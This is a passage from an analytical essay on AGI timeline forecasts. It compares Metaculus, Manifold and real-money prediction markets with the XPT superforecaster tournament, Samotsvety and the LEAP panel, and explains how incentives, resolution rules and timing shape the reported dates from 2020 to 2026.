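This difference explains an apparent disagreement about the strong AGI question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the Metaculus question, with the same resolution criteria and a range that ends in 2100. Its expected year was 2036.4 in April 2026. A month earlier, Longterm Wiki had recorded a Metaculus median of September 2032, nearly four years sooner.

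Comparing them properly requires the mean of the Metaculus forecast. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032 in August 2025, close enough to the March figure to use in its place. The quartiles were November 2027 and December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. If each of the first three quarters of the probability is spread evenly over its range, their average years are about 2027, 2030 and 2037.

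The last quarter starts in December 2041 and is harder to average. The mirror cannot pay out for any year beyond 2100, so later arrivals count as 2100. The mean then depends on what one assumes about that quarter:

| Average year in the last quarter | Mean of the whole forecast |
|---|---|
| 2042, the earliest possible | 2034 |
| 2051 | 2036 |
| 2060 | 2039 |
| 2071, an even spread to 2100 | 2041 |

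The last quarter only has to average 2051 to match the mirror. Forecasts usually give less probability to later years, so an average around 2060 is more plausible than the one an even spread would give, and it puts the overall mean at about 2039. Comparing a mean with a median can therefore account for the whole gap. If anything, the Manifold traders expected AGI slightly sooner than the Metaculus forecasters did.

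But the Manifold mirror has only 23 traders, and they have rarely traded on it. It showed an expected year of 2036.0 and the same 23 traders in both April and December 2025, so it would be a mistake to treat its price as a second crowd's current opinion.

*AGI When?* is a much busier market, with about 1,100 traders, but its headline has caused the same confusion. One user noticed that the page showed an expected year of 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. Another user explained that the headline was a weighted average. The market also counts any year after 2049 as 2049, which lowers the average. A third user thought an old gap with Metaculus had closed because both sites had reached 2030, but the user was comparing a mean with a median, and the two sites defined AGI differently.

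By May 2026, a copy of the page showed a headline year of 2046. To produce that figure, the catch-all would have to hold about 84% of the probability, assuming the rest averaged 2030. That is so far from other crowd forecasts that a display error seems more likely than a sharp change in the traders' expectations.

### What the real-money contracts pay for

Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet dollars on AGI. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such exchanges, uses the term "event contracts" for derivatives based on the outcome of an event, and describes them as typically having a binary payoff (CFTC, 2026). A winning share pays a dollar, so a price of 26 cents is read as roughly a 26% chance.

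Kalshi's AGI contracts depend on a company's announcement. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contracts on a crypto wallet's site, gives the rule for the longest of them: it pays Yes if OpenAI announces by the end of 2029 that it has attained AGI. The listing names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome. In April 2026, the prices were:

| OpenAI announces AGI | Price of Yes |
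|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 cents |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents |

Polymarket has used similar wording. Its 2025 contract, listed in Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025*, required OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it had created AGI, but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting as evidence. About 1,000 people traded $358,000 on it, and the last trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed Polymarket's next contract at 12%, on a volume of $78,000. Polymarket settles it through an "optimistic oracle", in which a proposed outcome stands unless someone disputes it.

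These contracts are easy to settle but are poor guides to when AGI will exist. They would resolve No if Google built AGI first or if OpenAI built it without calling it AGI, and they could resolve Yes if OpenAI defined AGI generously. Some people at OpenAI will also know about an announcement before the public does. In theory, insiders make prices more accurate by trading on what they know, but Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting with confidential information.

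The Kalshi prices don't give a median date for an announcement. The longest contract ends in 2029 and trades at 44 cents, so the median falls after that, but the prices don't show how long after.

### Money that comes back in decades

Exchanges have a good reason to prefer short deadlines, because a trader who buys a long-dated contract gives up the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. If safe investments pay 4% a year, a dollar invested in April 2026 would grow to about $1.16 by the end of 2029. Buying Yes on Kalshi at 44 cents and holding it to the deadline therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is at least 51%, and buying No at 56 cents only for someone who thinks it is below about 35%. Anyone whose estimate falls in between has no reason to trade, so the price could stay at 44 cents even if most of them thought the chance was 38%.

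The problem is far worse over several decades. *kalshi scraper*, a dataset of Kalshi's markets, includes a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before his death or August 2099, whichever comes first. In April 2026, a Yes share cost about 11 cents and a No share cost 90 cents. A trader certain that Musk would never go could make 10 cents on each No share, which over 30 years is a return of about 0.35% a year. With a return that low, the price of Yes can stay at 11 cents even if hardly anyone believes the chance is that high.

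Traders do not have to wait for the outcome, however. According to a guide from Manifold, they can sell their shares at a profit once others agree with them, which also frees up mana for other bets. An exchange could also pay interest on open positions, which would remove most of the gap between 35% and 51%. Selling early is less of a solution because it lets a trader profit from predicting what other traders will think in a year, when the market was supposed to improve those traders' judgement.

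### Winnings that may be worthless

AGI could also change what the payout is worth. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 and thinks that in half of those cases money will be useless, because people are either dead or have everything they want. A Yes share is then worth only 25 cents to that trader, even before interest. A No share keeps its full value because it pays out in a world without AGI. If many traders think this way, the market price will tend to be too low and the implied date too late.

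Metaculus points have the same weakness in an extreme form. In October 2026, 168 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Nobody would be alive to receive a score if that happened. A user who believed the chance was 20% would therefore score best by entering the lowest probability the site allows, so the 1% is very weak evidence of how likely extinction is.

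Traders betting on the date of AGI can again plan to sell before the upheaval, but somebody has to hold the shares at the end, and that person's doubts about the payout affect how much they will pay for the shares. The announcement contracts have less of this problem because OpenAI could announce AGI, and the exchange could pay, well before the economy changed much. Users who forecast for reputation or out of curiosity may not care about the payoff, which is probably why the AGI questions attract so many forecasts despite these incentives.

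### Scores that come late, or never

The strong AGI question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. Metaculus averages scores over that whole period and, if the question resolves early, scores each remaining day as zero. This rule stops users from gaming questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the end, such as whether someone will land on the Moon before 2030. If Metaculus ignored the days after an early Yes, users could gain by starting with a forecast near 100% and lowering it later.

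Under this rule, even a perfect AGI forecast would get few points. The best possible Baseline score on a date question is 183. If AGI arrived in November 2030, the question would have been live for about ten of its 179 years, so a user with the best possible forecast from the first day would get about 10 points. A user who joined with the same forecast in December 2026 would get about 4. The median score on Metaculus's numeric and date questions is 14, and many of those questions resolve within a user's working life.

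Some Metaculus questions are never scored. The site can annul a question if events overturn one of its assumptions, or resolve it as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened. For its most important questions, it appoints a Resolution Council, a person or group authorised to choose the outcome that best fits the criteria. This makes a result more likely, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement as well as the technology. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are constantly "gaming resolution criteria".

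Metaculus also has many AI questions with nearer deadlines, such as what the highest score on a reasoning benchmark will be before 2027. Users can build a track record on those questions, which gives readers some reason to trust their AGI dates, but only if skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores carries over to predicting AGI.

### Old forecasts and keen forecasters

With so little to gain, people may enter a date once and forget it. Metaculus automatically withdraws forecasts that users don't renew, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. That is about five weeks for a one-year question but nearly 18 years for the strong AGI question, so a forecast entered there today would remain until late 2044.

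The steep weights are a better safeguard, because a few dozen new entries can outweigh the old ones, but they don't prevent every odd result. In October 2026, the weak AGI question had a median of September 2027 but a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of those forecasts may have been out of date, or users may have thought that an existing system already met the criteria, pending a ruling.

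AI forecasters could solve the problem of neglected forecasts, since they can keep revisiting questions that people lose interest in. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, though he treats AI progress as an exception. Metaculus excludes bots from the community prediction by default, so the headline date still comes from people.

Relying on recent forecasts probably makes self-selection worse. If Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours suspects, those who revise their AGI dates most often are likely to be the most interested. Their errors may not cancel out, because they read the same authors and follow the same announcements. They are also the most likely to know about new results, so leaving them out would remove useful information along with the bias.

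Metaculus once tried to improve on its ordinary community prediction by giving more weight to users with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, the weighted version had an average penalty of 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary one. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024. The small difference in scores suggests that the ordinary method was already using most of the available skill. It doesn't show whether the group is biased about AGI, since a user with an excellent record on elections can share everyone else's assumptions about AI.

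Sceptics have a more direct remedy in prediction markets, where they can bet against the enthusiasts and win money if the enthusiasts are wrong. This works least well for distant dates, because sceptics may have to leave their money in the market until the enthusiasts abandon their view.

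## The superforecasters' case for later dates

The XPT offered sceptics cash for persuading people, a reward they could collect sooner than winnings from a bet on the 2060s. Its 169 participants had to explain their forecasts in writing, and these explanations show why people with excellent records on short-range forecasts thought in 2022 that advanced AI was decades away. Four years later, some of their reasons can be checked.

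### Four months of argument

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

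All participants answered the questions about existential risk and received a random selection of 45 other questions. That is probably why fewer than half of the 80 superforecasters gave a date for advanced AI. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. The organisers also set aside money for accuracy bonuses on short-range questions, payable in 2024 and 2030.

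Neither group was a random sample. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them counted as experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the tournament's report quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Concern about AI is common in that movement. Karger also remembers three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If people who worry less about AI also expect it later, superforecasters as a whole might have given a date even later than 2060.

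### Paying people to predict each other

A small bonus payable in 2100 won't motivate anyone to work harder on a forecast for that year. For distant questions, the XPT therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which people earn money by predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic method. The organisers put forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to research the question carefully does best by researching it carefully too.

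They give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. They could settle on any of the three numbers, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by answering 500 million too.

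The method works less well when a forecaster expects the others to be wrong. In a simple version of the paper's model, a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize should report:

forecast = (α × T + π × G) / (α + π)

T is the forecaster's own best estimate, and G is what they expect the group to say. α and π are the weights they put on being right and on the prize, respectively. If T and G are the same, the forecaster reports an honest estimate. If an expert believes AGI will arrive in 2040, expects the group to say 2060, and cares four times as much about the prize as about being right, they should report 2056.

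Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small among people with strong track records, since nobody has much reason to expect them to be biased. That assumption is hard to defend for AI, because an expert may respect superforecasters' judgement on elections and still think they underestimate language models.

Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has seen an impressive unreleased model should ignore it if the other group hasn't heard of it. The suggested remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article but not for a company secret that none of the 50 could find. Forecasters might also be lazy or collude with a friend in the other group, though organisers can discourage this by making teams anonymous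 and requiring visible contributions to the discussion.

The evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from much shorter-term questions. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. Some competed to be closest to the outcome and others to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, while a control group had no reward for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes for accuracy, an incentive that nobody in either group has on a question about 2060.

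A second test shows that groups can agree and still be inaccurate. Two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect Covid deaths in the United States, and their rankings of the policies were very similar (a correlation of 0.83). Yet their combined median forecast for deaths without any new policy was 280,000 in 2020, when the actual figure was about 379,000, and 110,000 in 2021, when about 317,000 people died in the first nine months. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

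The XPT used a modified version of reciprocal scoring for its questions on existential risk. Participants gave their own beliefs, with no reward for accuracy, and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. The published risk figures mainly report the participants' own beliefs. Hadshar describes reciprocal scoring as the incentive for long-run questions in general, including those on AI timelines. Under either method, participants would not be rewarded if a forecast of 2060 proved correct.

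The organisers also hoped that skill at predicting other participants' views might be an early sign of skill at long-range forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This would support the sceptics if the two skills are related, but nobody has yet shown that they are.

### Fourteen years between the groups

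Hadshar gives these medians for the two AGI questions:

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 90% range | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |
| Number answering | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
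| Number answering | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

The groups disagreed more about when AGI would arrive than about whether it would. On the Bostrom question, their forecasts were 25 percentage points apart for 2050 but only about 10 apart for 2100. A typical superforecaster gave advanced AI about a 5% chance of arriving by 2035, while a typical expert gave it the same chance by 2029.

XPT participants also forecast when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human help. The gap was similar on this very different question, with Karger giving the superforecasters' answer as 2050 and the AI specialists' as 2038. This suggests that the groups disagreed about the general pace of progress rather than about one of the four tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports overall parity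 in accuracy between the groups on the 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Who changed their minds

Over the four months, the superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together. The standard deviation of their median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, and the spread of their answers on Bostrom fell by 42%. Among the AI specialists, the spread grew by 35% on advanced AI and by 207% on Bostrom.

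The last figure comes from only five specialists, so one person could have a large effect on it. Suppose their forecasts began at 40%, 45%, 45%, 50% and 50%. If one of the people at 50% moved to 75%, the standard deviation would more than triple, while the median would stay at 45%. The superforecasters' convergence comes from a larger group, so it is less likely to be an accident. They may have learned from each other's arguments. They may also have moved towards their peers' views, which reciprocal scoring encourages.

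Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that debate did not materially change either group's views on the risks. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they had little fear of soon being proved wrong.

Participants had more mundane explanations. One said they had waited more than a week for comments on a forecast and had forgotten the details by then. Another wished for calls instead of comment threads. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), which removed many of the people who might have persuaded others.

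The institute then held a more intensive debate among 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their estimates of the risk hardly converged. But the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Karger was surprised by how much of the dispute was about timing. People who expect AI later don't necessarily think its abilities have a permanent limit.

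### Whether scaling would be enough

Each XPT team wrote a summary of its members' arguments, and Hadshar has collected quotations from them. Since the later teams mixed superforecasters with experts, readers can't tell which group an argument came from. One team thought its members differed mainly in that some projected from the impressive models of the past year or two, while others took a longer view of a field about 75 years old.

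The most common technical argument for later dates was that larger models would not be enough to reach AGI. Several teams expected AGI to need at least one fundamental breakthrough, and one called current research a dead end. Another pointed out that earlier methods had also expanded what AI could do before they reached their limits, and that the early part of an S-shaped curve doesn't show where it will level off.

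That last point is mathematically sound. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is k(1 − x/L), where k is the initial rate, x is the current level and L is the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only 1%, which would be very hard to detect in noisy data. At 10% of the ceiling, it has slowed by only 10%.

The counterargument was the scaling hypothesis, the view that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. One team added that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress, and that developers might not have to overcome every bottleneck. The scaling laws have mostly held since then, which is substantial evidence for scaling. Scaling could still reach a limit, but the people who expected it to fail soon were wrong.

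Some participants argued that AI did well only where large, reliable datasets existed, and that most human behaviour had never been digitised. Hadshar records no direct reply. The later evidence is mixed. AI has made especially fast progress in programming, where there is plenty of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. That progress shows how far AI can get with good data, but leaves open how well it will do at work that people rarely write down.

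### The last 10%

Another argument was that the last part of the problem would be the hardest. One team, citing driverless cars, said that the first 90% of the problem takes about 10% of the work. Another thought that much recent progress had been proofs of concept or easy gains. A team on the other side replied that AI researchers had often defined seemingly impossible tasks and then achieved them within a decade or two.

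How long the final stretch takes depends on how fast effort grows. Suppose the first 90% of progress took ten years and a tenth of the total work. If people keep working at the same rate, the rest will take another 90 years. If the total work done so far grows by 30% a year instead, it will reach the required ten times its current level in about nine years. The example of driverless cars can therefore support a very late date or a fairly early one.

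This argument is difficult to test in advance because nobody knows how much work it will take to remove most of the failures that remain in AI systems. Recent systems can do long tasks but still fail too often for many jobs, where an employee who failed at one task in five might be fired. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a person about three hours, with 80% reliability.

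Participants also doubted that one system could do many different things well. They noted that the best systems were still highly specialised, and expected a demanding Turing test to expose this. Somebody replied that Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games, caption images and control a robot arm, had already shown that one AI could handle diverse tasks. This was a weak reply at the time, because DeepMind had trained Gato on those kinds of tasks, so its performance was little evidence about new ones. But the doubt about combining skills looks weaker now that the same commercial language models write software, answer questions across academic fields and hold long conversations. Learning a new skill as quickly as a person does is a separate matter, and the XPT's video-game test was partly about that.

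### Wars, slumps and deliberate delays

Other reasons had little to do with the technology. One team thought that wars might halt progress, but added that they could also speed it up by starting an arms race. Neither effect has been clearly tested. In his interview, Karger also says that a war between major powers might lead to an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

Teams also mentioned economic downturns and doubted that spending could keep growing. One cited an estimate that, if the 2018 trend continued, the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the budgets of the biggest companies. Others replied that optical or quantum computers might suddenly make computation much cheaper. Spending on single runs fell far short of $200 billion, but training compute has still grown about fivefold a year on conventional chips. Spending growth did slow, but much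 less than the argument for later dates required.

Some participants expected governments to restrict AI if fears about it grew, or developers to slow down on purpose. The best reply is again that an arms race gives a country that fears falling behind a reason not to slow down. The AI Futures Project leaves government delays out of its forecasts, so a superforecaster who agreed with every number in its model could still reasonably give a later date.

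Participants also listed rarer obstacles. Hackers, protesters and hostile states might target AGI by poisoning its training data or sabotaging its data centres. A catastrophe unrelated to AI might stop research. One team noted that anyone who gives human extinction more than a 5% chance should answer "never" for the upper end of the range. Another team, referring to Bostrom, raised the possibility that we live in a simulation whose operators would prevent us from building AGI. None of these obstacles can explain much of the gap in median dates unless a forecaster thinks it quite likely.

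### Distrust of earlier forecasts

Many participants distrusted people who predicted AGI soon. They cited Kurzweil's failed predictions for 2019 and said that experts tend to be optimistic about their own fields. Some were also suspicious of Metaculus. One team noticed that the XPT's four tests were easier than Metaculus's strong AGI question, which then had a median of 2043, so Metaculus users would presumably give the XPT question an earlier date. The team probably expected a later date, because it thought those users underestimated how hard it would be to combine so many abilities.

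Participants who disagreed replied that recent AI forecasts had been too cautious. Systems were reaching milestones earlier than experts had predicted, and the median on Metaculus's weak AGI question had moved six years closer in 2022 alone. Some participants also argued for deferring to Metaculus, which had a solid record, and to people such as Cotra who had studied the question at length.

Events since then have supported the reply. Cotra's 2020 dates now look too late, and long-range forecasts have generally moved earlier. This doesn't show that Metaculus was right about AGI, since its strong AGI question is still open. But forecasters can no longer assume that predictions about AI will be too early.

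### Samotsvety's earlier dates

Forecasters with strong short-range records do not always expect late dates. In January 2023, less than three months after the XPT closed, eight members of a forecasting group gave probabilities that averaged 31% for AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts. They were to follow the spirit of this definition rather than its exact wording.

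The individual medians of Samotsvety's members ranged from 2034 to 2060, with an average of 2041. Their median, the measure the XPT used, was 2038, which is 22 years earlier than the XPT superforecasters' date of 2060. Only Samotsvety's most sceptical member gave a date that late.

Samotsvety's members had followed AI closely. Most had at least read a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which they discussed over several weekly meetings. They had also spent a lot of time using the latest systems. They acknowledge that people who find AI important may have been more likely to take part. Their forecasting record, like the superforecasters', comes mostly from questions that resolve within a year.

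But following AI closely can't be the whole explanation, because much the same people had recently given later dates. On a similar question, they had previously estimated a 32% chance within 20 years (by late 2042) and 73% by 2100. In January, they put the chance by 2042 at about 50%. A straight line between the two earlier figures crosses 50% in about 2068. Their curve probably rose faster at first, so the 50% date would be somewhat earlier, but still much closer to the XPT's date than to their January one. ChatGPT came out between the end of the XPT and the January meeting, so some of the gap between the two groups may be due to timing.

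Samotsvety attributes the change partly to more time with new systems and partly to a change of method. Some members still gave weight to Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of an event from how long people have waited for it. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is:

m / (n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 75 years of AI research without success by the start of 2023, gives a probability of about 10% by the end of 2030, 27% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. As a group, however, the forecasters had come to rely more on imagining how AI would progress year by year. This change of method alone can move a median forecast by decades.

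The XPT superforecasters gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, far less than the 10% the formula gives from the age of the field alone. Requiring Bostrom's affirmation could explain some of the difference, but they must also have had specific reasons to think AGI was very unlikely to arrive that soon.

Samotsvety roughly estimated the effect of one obstacle that XPT teams had discussed. The group thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely without a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, which would raise its forecast from 31% to about 37%. That difference is noticeable but small compared with the gap between its forecast and the XPT's.

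### Superforecasters in 2026

After many experts dropped out of the XPT, Karger concluded that it was better to survey experts than to ask them for four months of debate. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) takes this approach. Since the summer of 2025, it has regularly sent new questions to more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public, and it repeats some questions to see how opinions change.

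The eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% among both superforecasters and experts. The median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, so superforecasters now expected it slightly earlier.

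These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and a 50% chance that it then comes by 2047, the overall chance of AGI by 2047 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. For experts, that year is about 2057, halfway between their median of 2050 and their upper quartile of 2065. If the superforecasters' answers have a similar spread, their overall chance reaches 50% in the mid-2050s.

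The XPT's date of 2060 had no such condition. After adjusting for that difference, superforecasters' date has moved perhaps five years earlier rather than 13. But LEAP's definition covers nearly all office work, which is far more demanding than the XPT's four tests, so their opinion of AI's prospects has probably changed more than the dates suggest.

Some of the movement could also come from a change in who answered, but responses to another LEAP question show that this can't explain all of it. The question asked people to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, about twice the experts' increase.

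The superforecasters also gave an earlier date than the experts for a nearer milestone, AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. They expected it by 2028, and the experts by 2030. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. Getting from there to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings, or about ten months at the pace the AI Futures Project had adopted that spring, so even the superforecasters' date left room for a considerable slowdown.

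## How the gaps between the forecasts changed, 2020 to 2026

In spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AGI in 2047, about 15 years later than the median of August 2032 on Metaculus's strong AGI question. In October 2022, the median on the same question was 20 years earlier than the XPT superforecasters' date. Between those comparisons, the Metaculus median fell to 2030, rose back to 2033 and began to fall again. The size of the gap therefore depends on the month it is measured and on which Metaculus question is used.

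The weak question is the older of the two. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put it to Metaculus users in January of that year, and the strong question followed in August. These are the medians on dates for which a figure survives:

| Snapshot | Weak question | Strong question | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | – |
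| August 2020 | 2032 | – | – |
| February 2021 | 2036 | – | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | 15 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | – | – |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | 12 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 6 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 | 5 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | – |
| Summer 2025 | April–May 2027 | July 2032 | 5 |
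| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 6 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | August 2032 | 4 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 3 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians for early 2020 and for the springs of 2022 and 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gives the median for February 2021. The figures for August 2020 and October 2021 are less reliable because they come from a reader's comment on a forum post, *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). The pair of figures for October 2022 comes from Hadshar, the pair for spring 2026 comes from Longterm Wiki, and the rest come from Metaculus. Metaculus's newest medians date from between mid-May and October 2026.

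Much the same users probably answer both Metaculus questions, so the last column shows how much the criteria matter. In early 2022, the choice of question changed the Metaculus date used in a comparison by about 15 years, and it now changes it by about three.

### Cotra and the crowd before 2022

Cotra's 2020 report put TAI at about 2050. The weak question's median started that year near the same date, though with only about 20 forecasters. By August it had fallen to 2032, 18 years earlier than Cotra's estimate. It then moved back towards her estimate, reaching 2047 in October 2021.

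Nobody has explained that drift very well. The reader who recalled the figures wondered whether people had lost patience waiting for OpenAI to announce GPT-4. The strong question's median also moved later throughout 2021. When *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported the medians for March 2023, another reader remembered 2021 as a year full of results in favour of scaling, which should have moved the dates earlier.

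By early spring 2022, the Metaculus crowd's forecast was about seven years later than Cotra's on the strong question and nearly eight years earlier on the weak one. Critics could therefore have cited Metaculus to argue either that her model was too aggressive or that it was too cautious.

### Who moved first in 2022

In late March and early April 2022, Google and DeepMind published strong results from new language models, including PaLM and Chinchilla, and OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The weak question's median fell from 2043 to 2039 in about a week and had reached 2036 by 12 April. The forum post that reported the fall included a guess that recent papers had caused it.

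The forecast dates kept getting earlier into the summer of 2022. In July 2020, Metaculus (2020) had opened a question in which users predicted the date that top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022. When forecasting closed in late April 2022, the median prediction was May 2035, with half the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The top forecasters' date on 1 July was June 2030, so the median was about five years too late, even though forecasting had closed after the spring's papers and only nine weeks earlier. Only 81 people took part, and some of their predictions may have been out of date. The question presumably used the weak criteria for AGI, because the strong question didn't exist when this one opened.

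The crowd had already moved about 12 years on the weak question when Cotra published her revision in August, which moved her median by ten years. The order is less clear for the strong question. One XPT team reported a median of 2042 after a fall of 15 years "in recent months", which agrees with The Decoder's starting point of 2057. But the team also mentioned Cotra's revision as recent news, so some of the fall may have come after it. An XPT team also cited a fall of six years on the weak question during 2022, which is less than half of that year's change.

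The crowd moved before Cotra did, but that doesn't prove it had noticed something she missed. She was writing up two years of changes in her views, and her main reason, that automating AI research would be enough for TAI, had little to do with that spring's models. Some of the crowd's movement may also have come from new members. The weak question had 284 forecasters a month before the April post and 354 when readers discussed it. Under Metaculus's current weights, the newest 70 of 354 entries carry about 87% of the total weight. Newcomers could have moved the median by years without any existing user changing their mind. One commenter could not tell whether the fall was a thoughtful response to the papers or people panicking and following each other.

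The forecasts of Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both later worked on the AI Futures Model, don't fit a simple order either. In November 2020, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds that the world would pass a "point of no return" by 2030, and by August 2021 his median for advanced AI was about 2029. His timelines were shorter than both Cotra's and the crowd's. Lifland still had a median of about 2050 in July 2022, when he wrote that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks.

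### The crowd pulls ahead

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Ten days after GPT-4 came out, Leong reported that Metaculus forecasters put weak AGI a little over two years away and strong AGI about ten years away. The Decoder reported medians from about that time of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for strong AGI.

In 2023, the compute models gave later dates than the crowd, with 2036 from Epoch AI's Direct Approach and 2043 from Davidson's takeoff model. The crowd and Cotra had agreed on 2040 only months before, but the gap between the crowd and the models then reopened in the opposite direction.

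For nearly two years after that, the strong question's median on Metaculus hardly changed. In December 2024 it was 1 January 2032, three months later than the median in spring 2023. By February 2025 it had dropped to 4 April 2030. An analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki found the same low point, in mid-2030.

### Later dates in 2025

The strong median then moved later, to July 2032 in August 2025 and to June 2033 in late October. That put it seven and a half years away, up from five years in February.

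The median on the weak AGI question also moved later, but more slowly. It was 11 December 2026 at the turn of 2024–25, between 19 April and 2 May 2027 in summer 2025, and 11 April 2028 in spring 2026, a delay of about a year for every year that passed. The median date was roughly two years away in March 2023 and again three years later.

The modellers also moved their forecasts to later dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in February 2025 to 2030 in November, and Lifland's moved from 2031 in April to 2035 in November. Much of Lifland's change came from his own forecasting models. In July he cited corrections to the *AI 2027* timelines model and evidence that AI had slowed some programmers down, and in November he cited early results from the model's successor. Kokotajlo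 said events were going somewhat slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Newspapers made the shift to later dates look larger than it was. In January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland complained that several papers had compared the date in their scenario, which was closer to a mode (the single most likely year), with a median from the new model. Some had also mistaken the forecast on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, though it used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by two or three years since *AI 2027* came out.

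### Earlier dates in 2026

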